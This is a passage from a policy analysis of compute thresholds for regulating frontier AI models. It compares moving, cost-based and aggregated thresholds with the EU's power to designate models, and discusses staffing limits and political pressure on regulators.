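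Lawmakers could also let the threshold move. Kumar and Manning examined one set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast. But whether a developer was covered would then depend on its rivals' training runs. If the largest run rose from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷, new models between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ would no longer be covered, although they would be no safer than before.

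A threshold set in dollars would allow more computing as computing became cheaper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, used a training cost of $100 million. But developers can adjust a cost more easily than a count of operations, since they might buy computing from an affiliate at a discount.

Aggregation rules matter because developers can divide training among companies or sites. The rules should count all the computation that contributed to a model, whoever did the work. The EU's guidelines partly do this, but their one-third test for modifications leaves a gap. To close it, regulators would need records from every contributor, which may be hard to get when one company modifies another's published model without any contact between them.

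Designation deals best with capable models below the threshold, because officials can look at what a model does, but it requires enough experts. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 77 models will be above 10²⁵ by the end of 2026, or about two per staff member, not counting any models below the threshold. The real workload is somewhat lighter, because not all of those models fall under EU law and one developer may have several.

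Officials with discretion can also come under pressure. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American chip export licences, pushed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A fixed limit would have left less room for such pressure, but Nvidia had designed chips to fall below two fixed limits in little more than a year. The EU's combination of a threshold and a power to designate is probably the best available, as long as developers expect the Commission to use that power.
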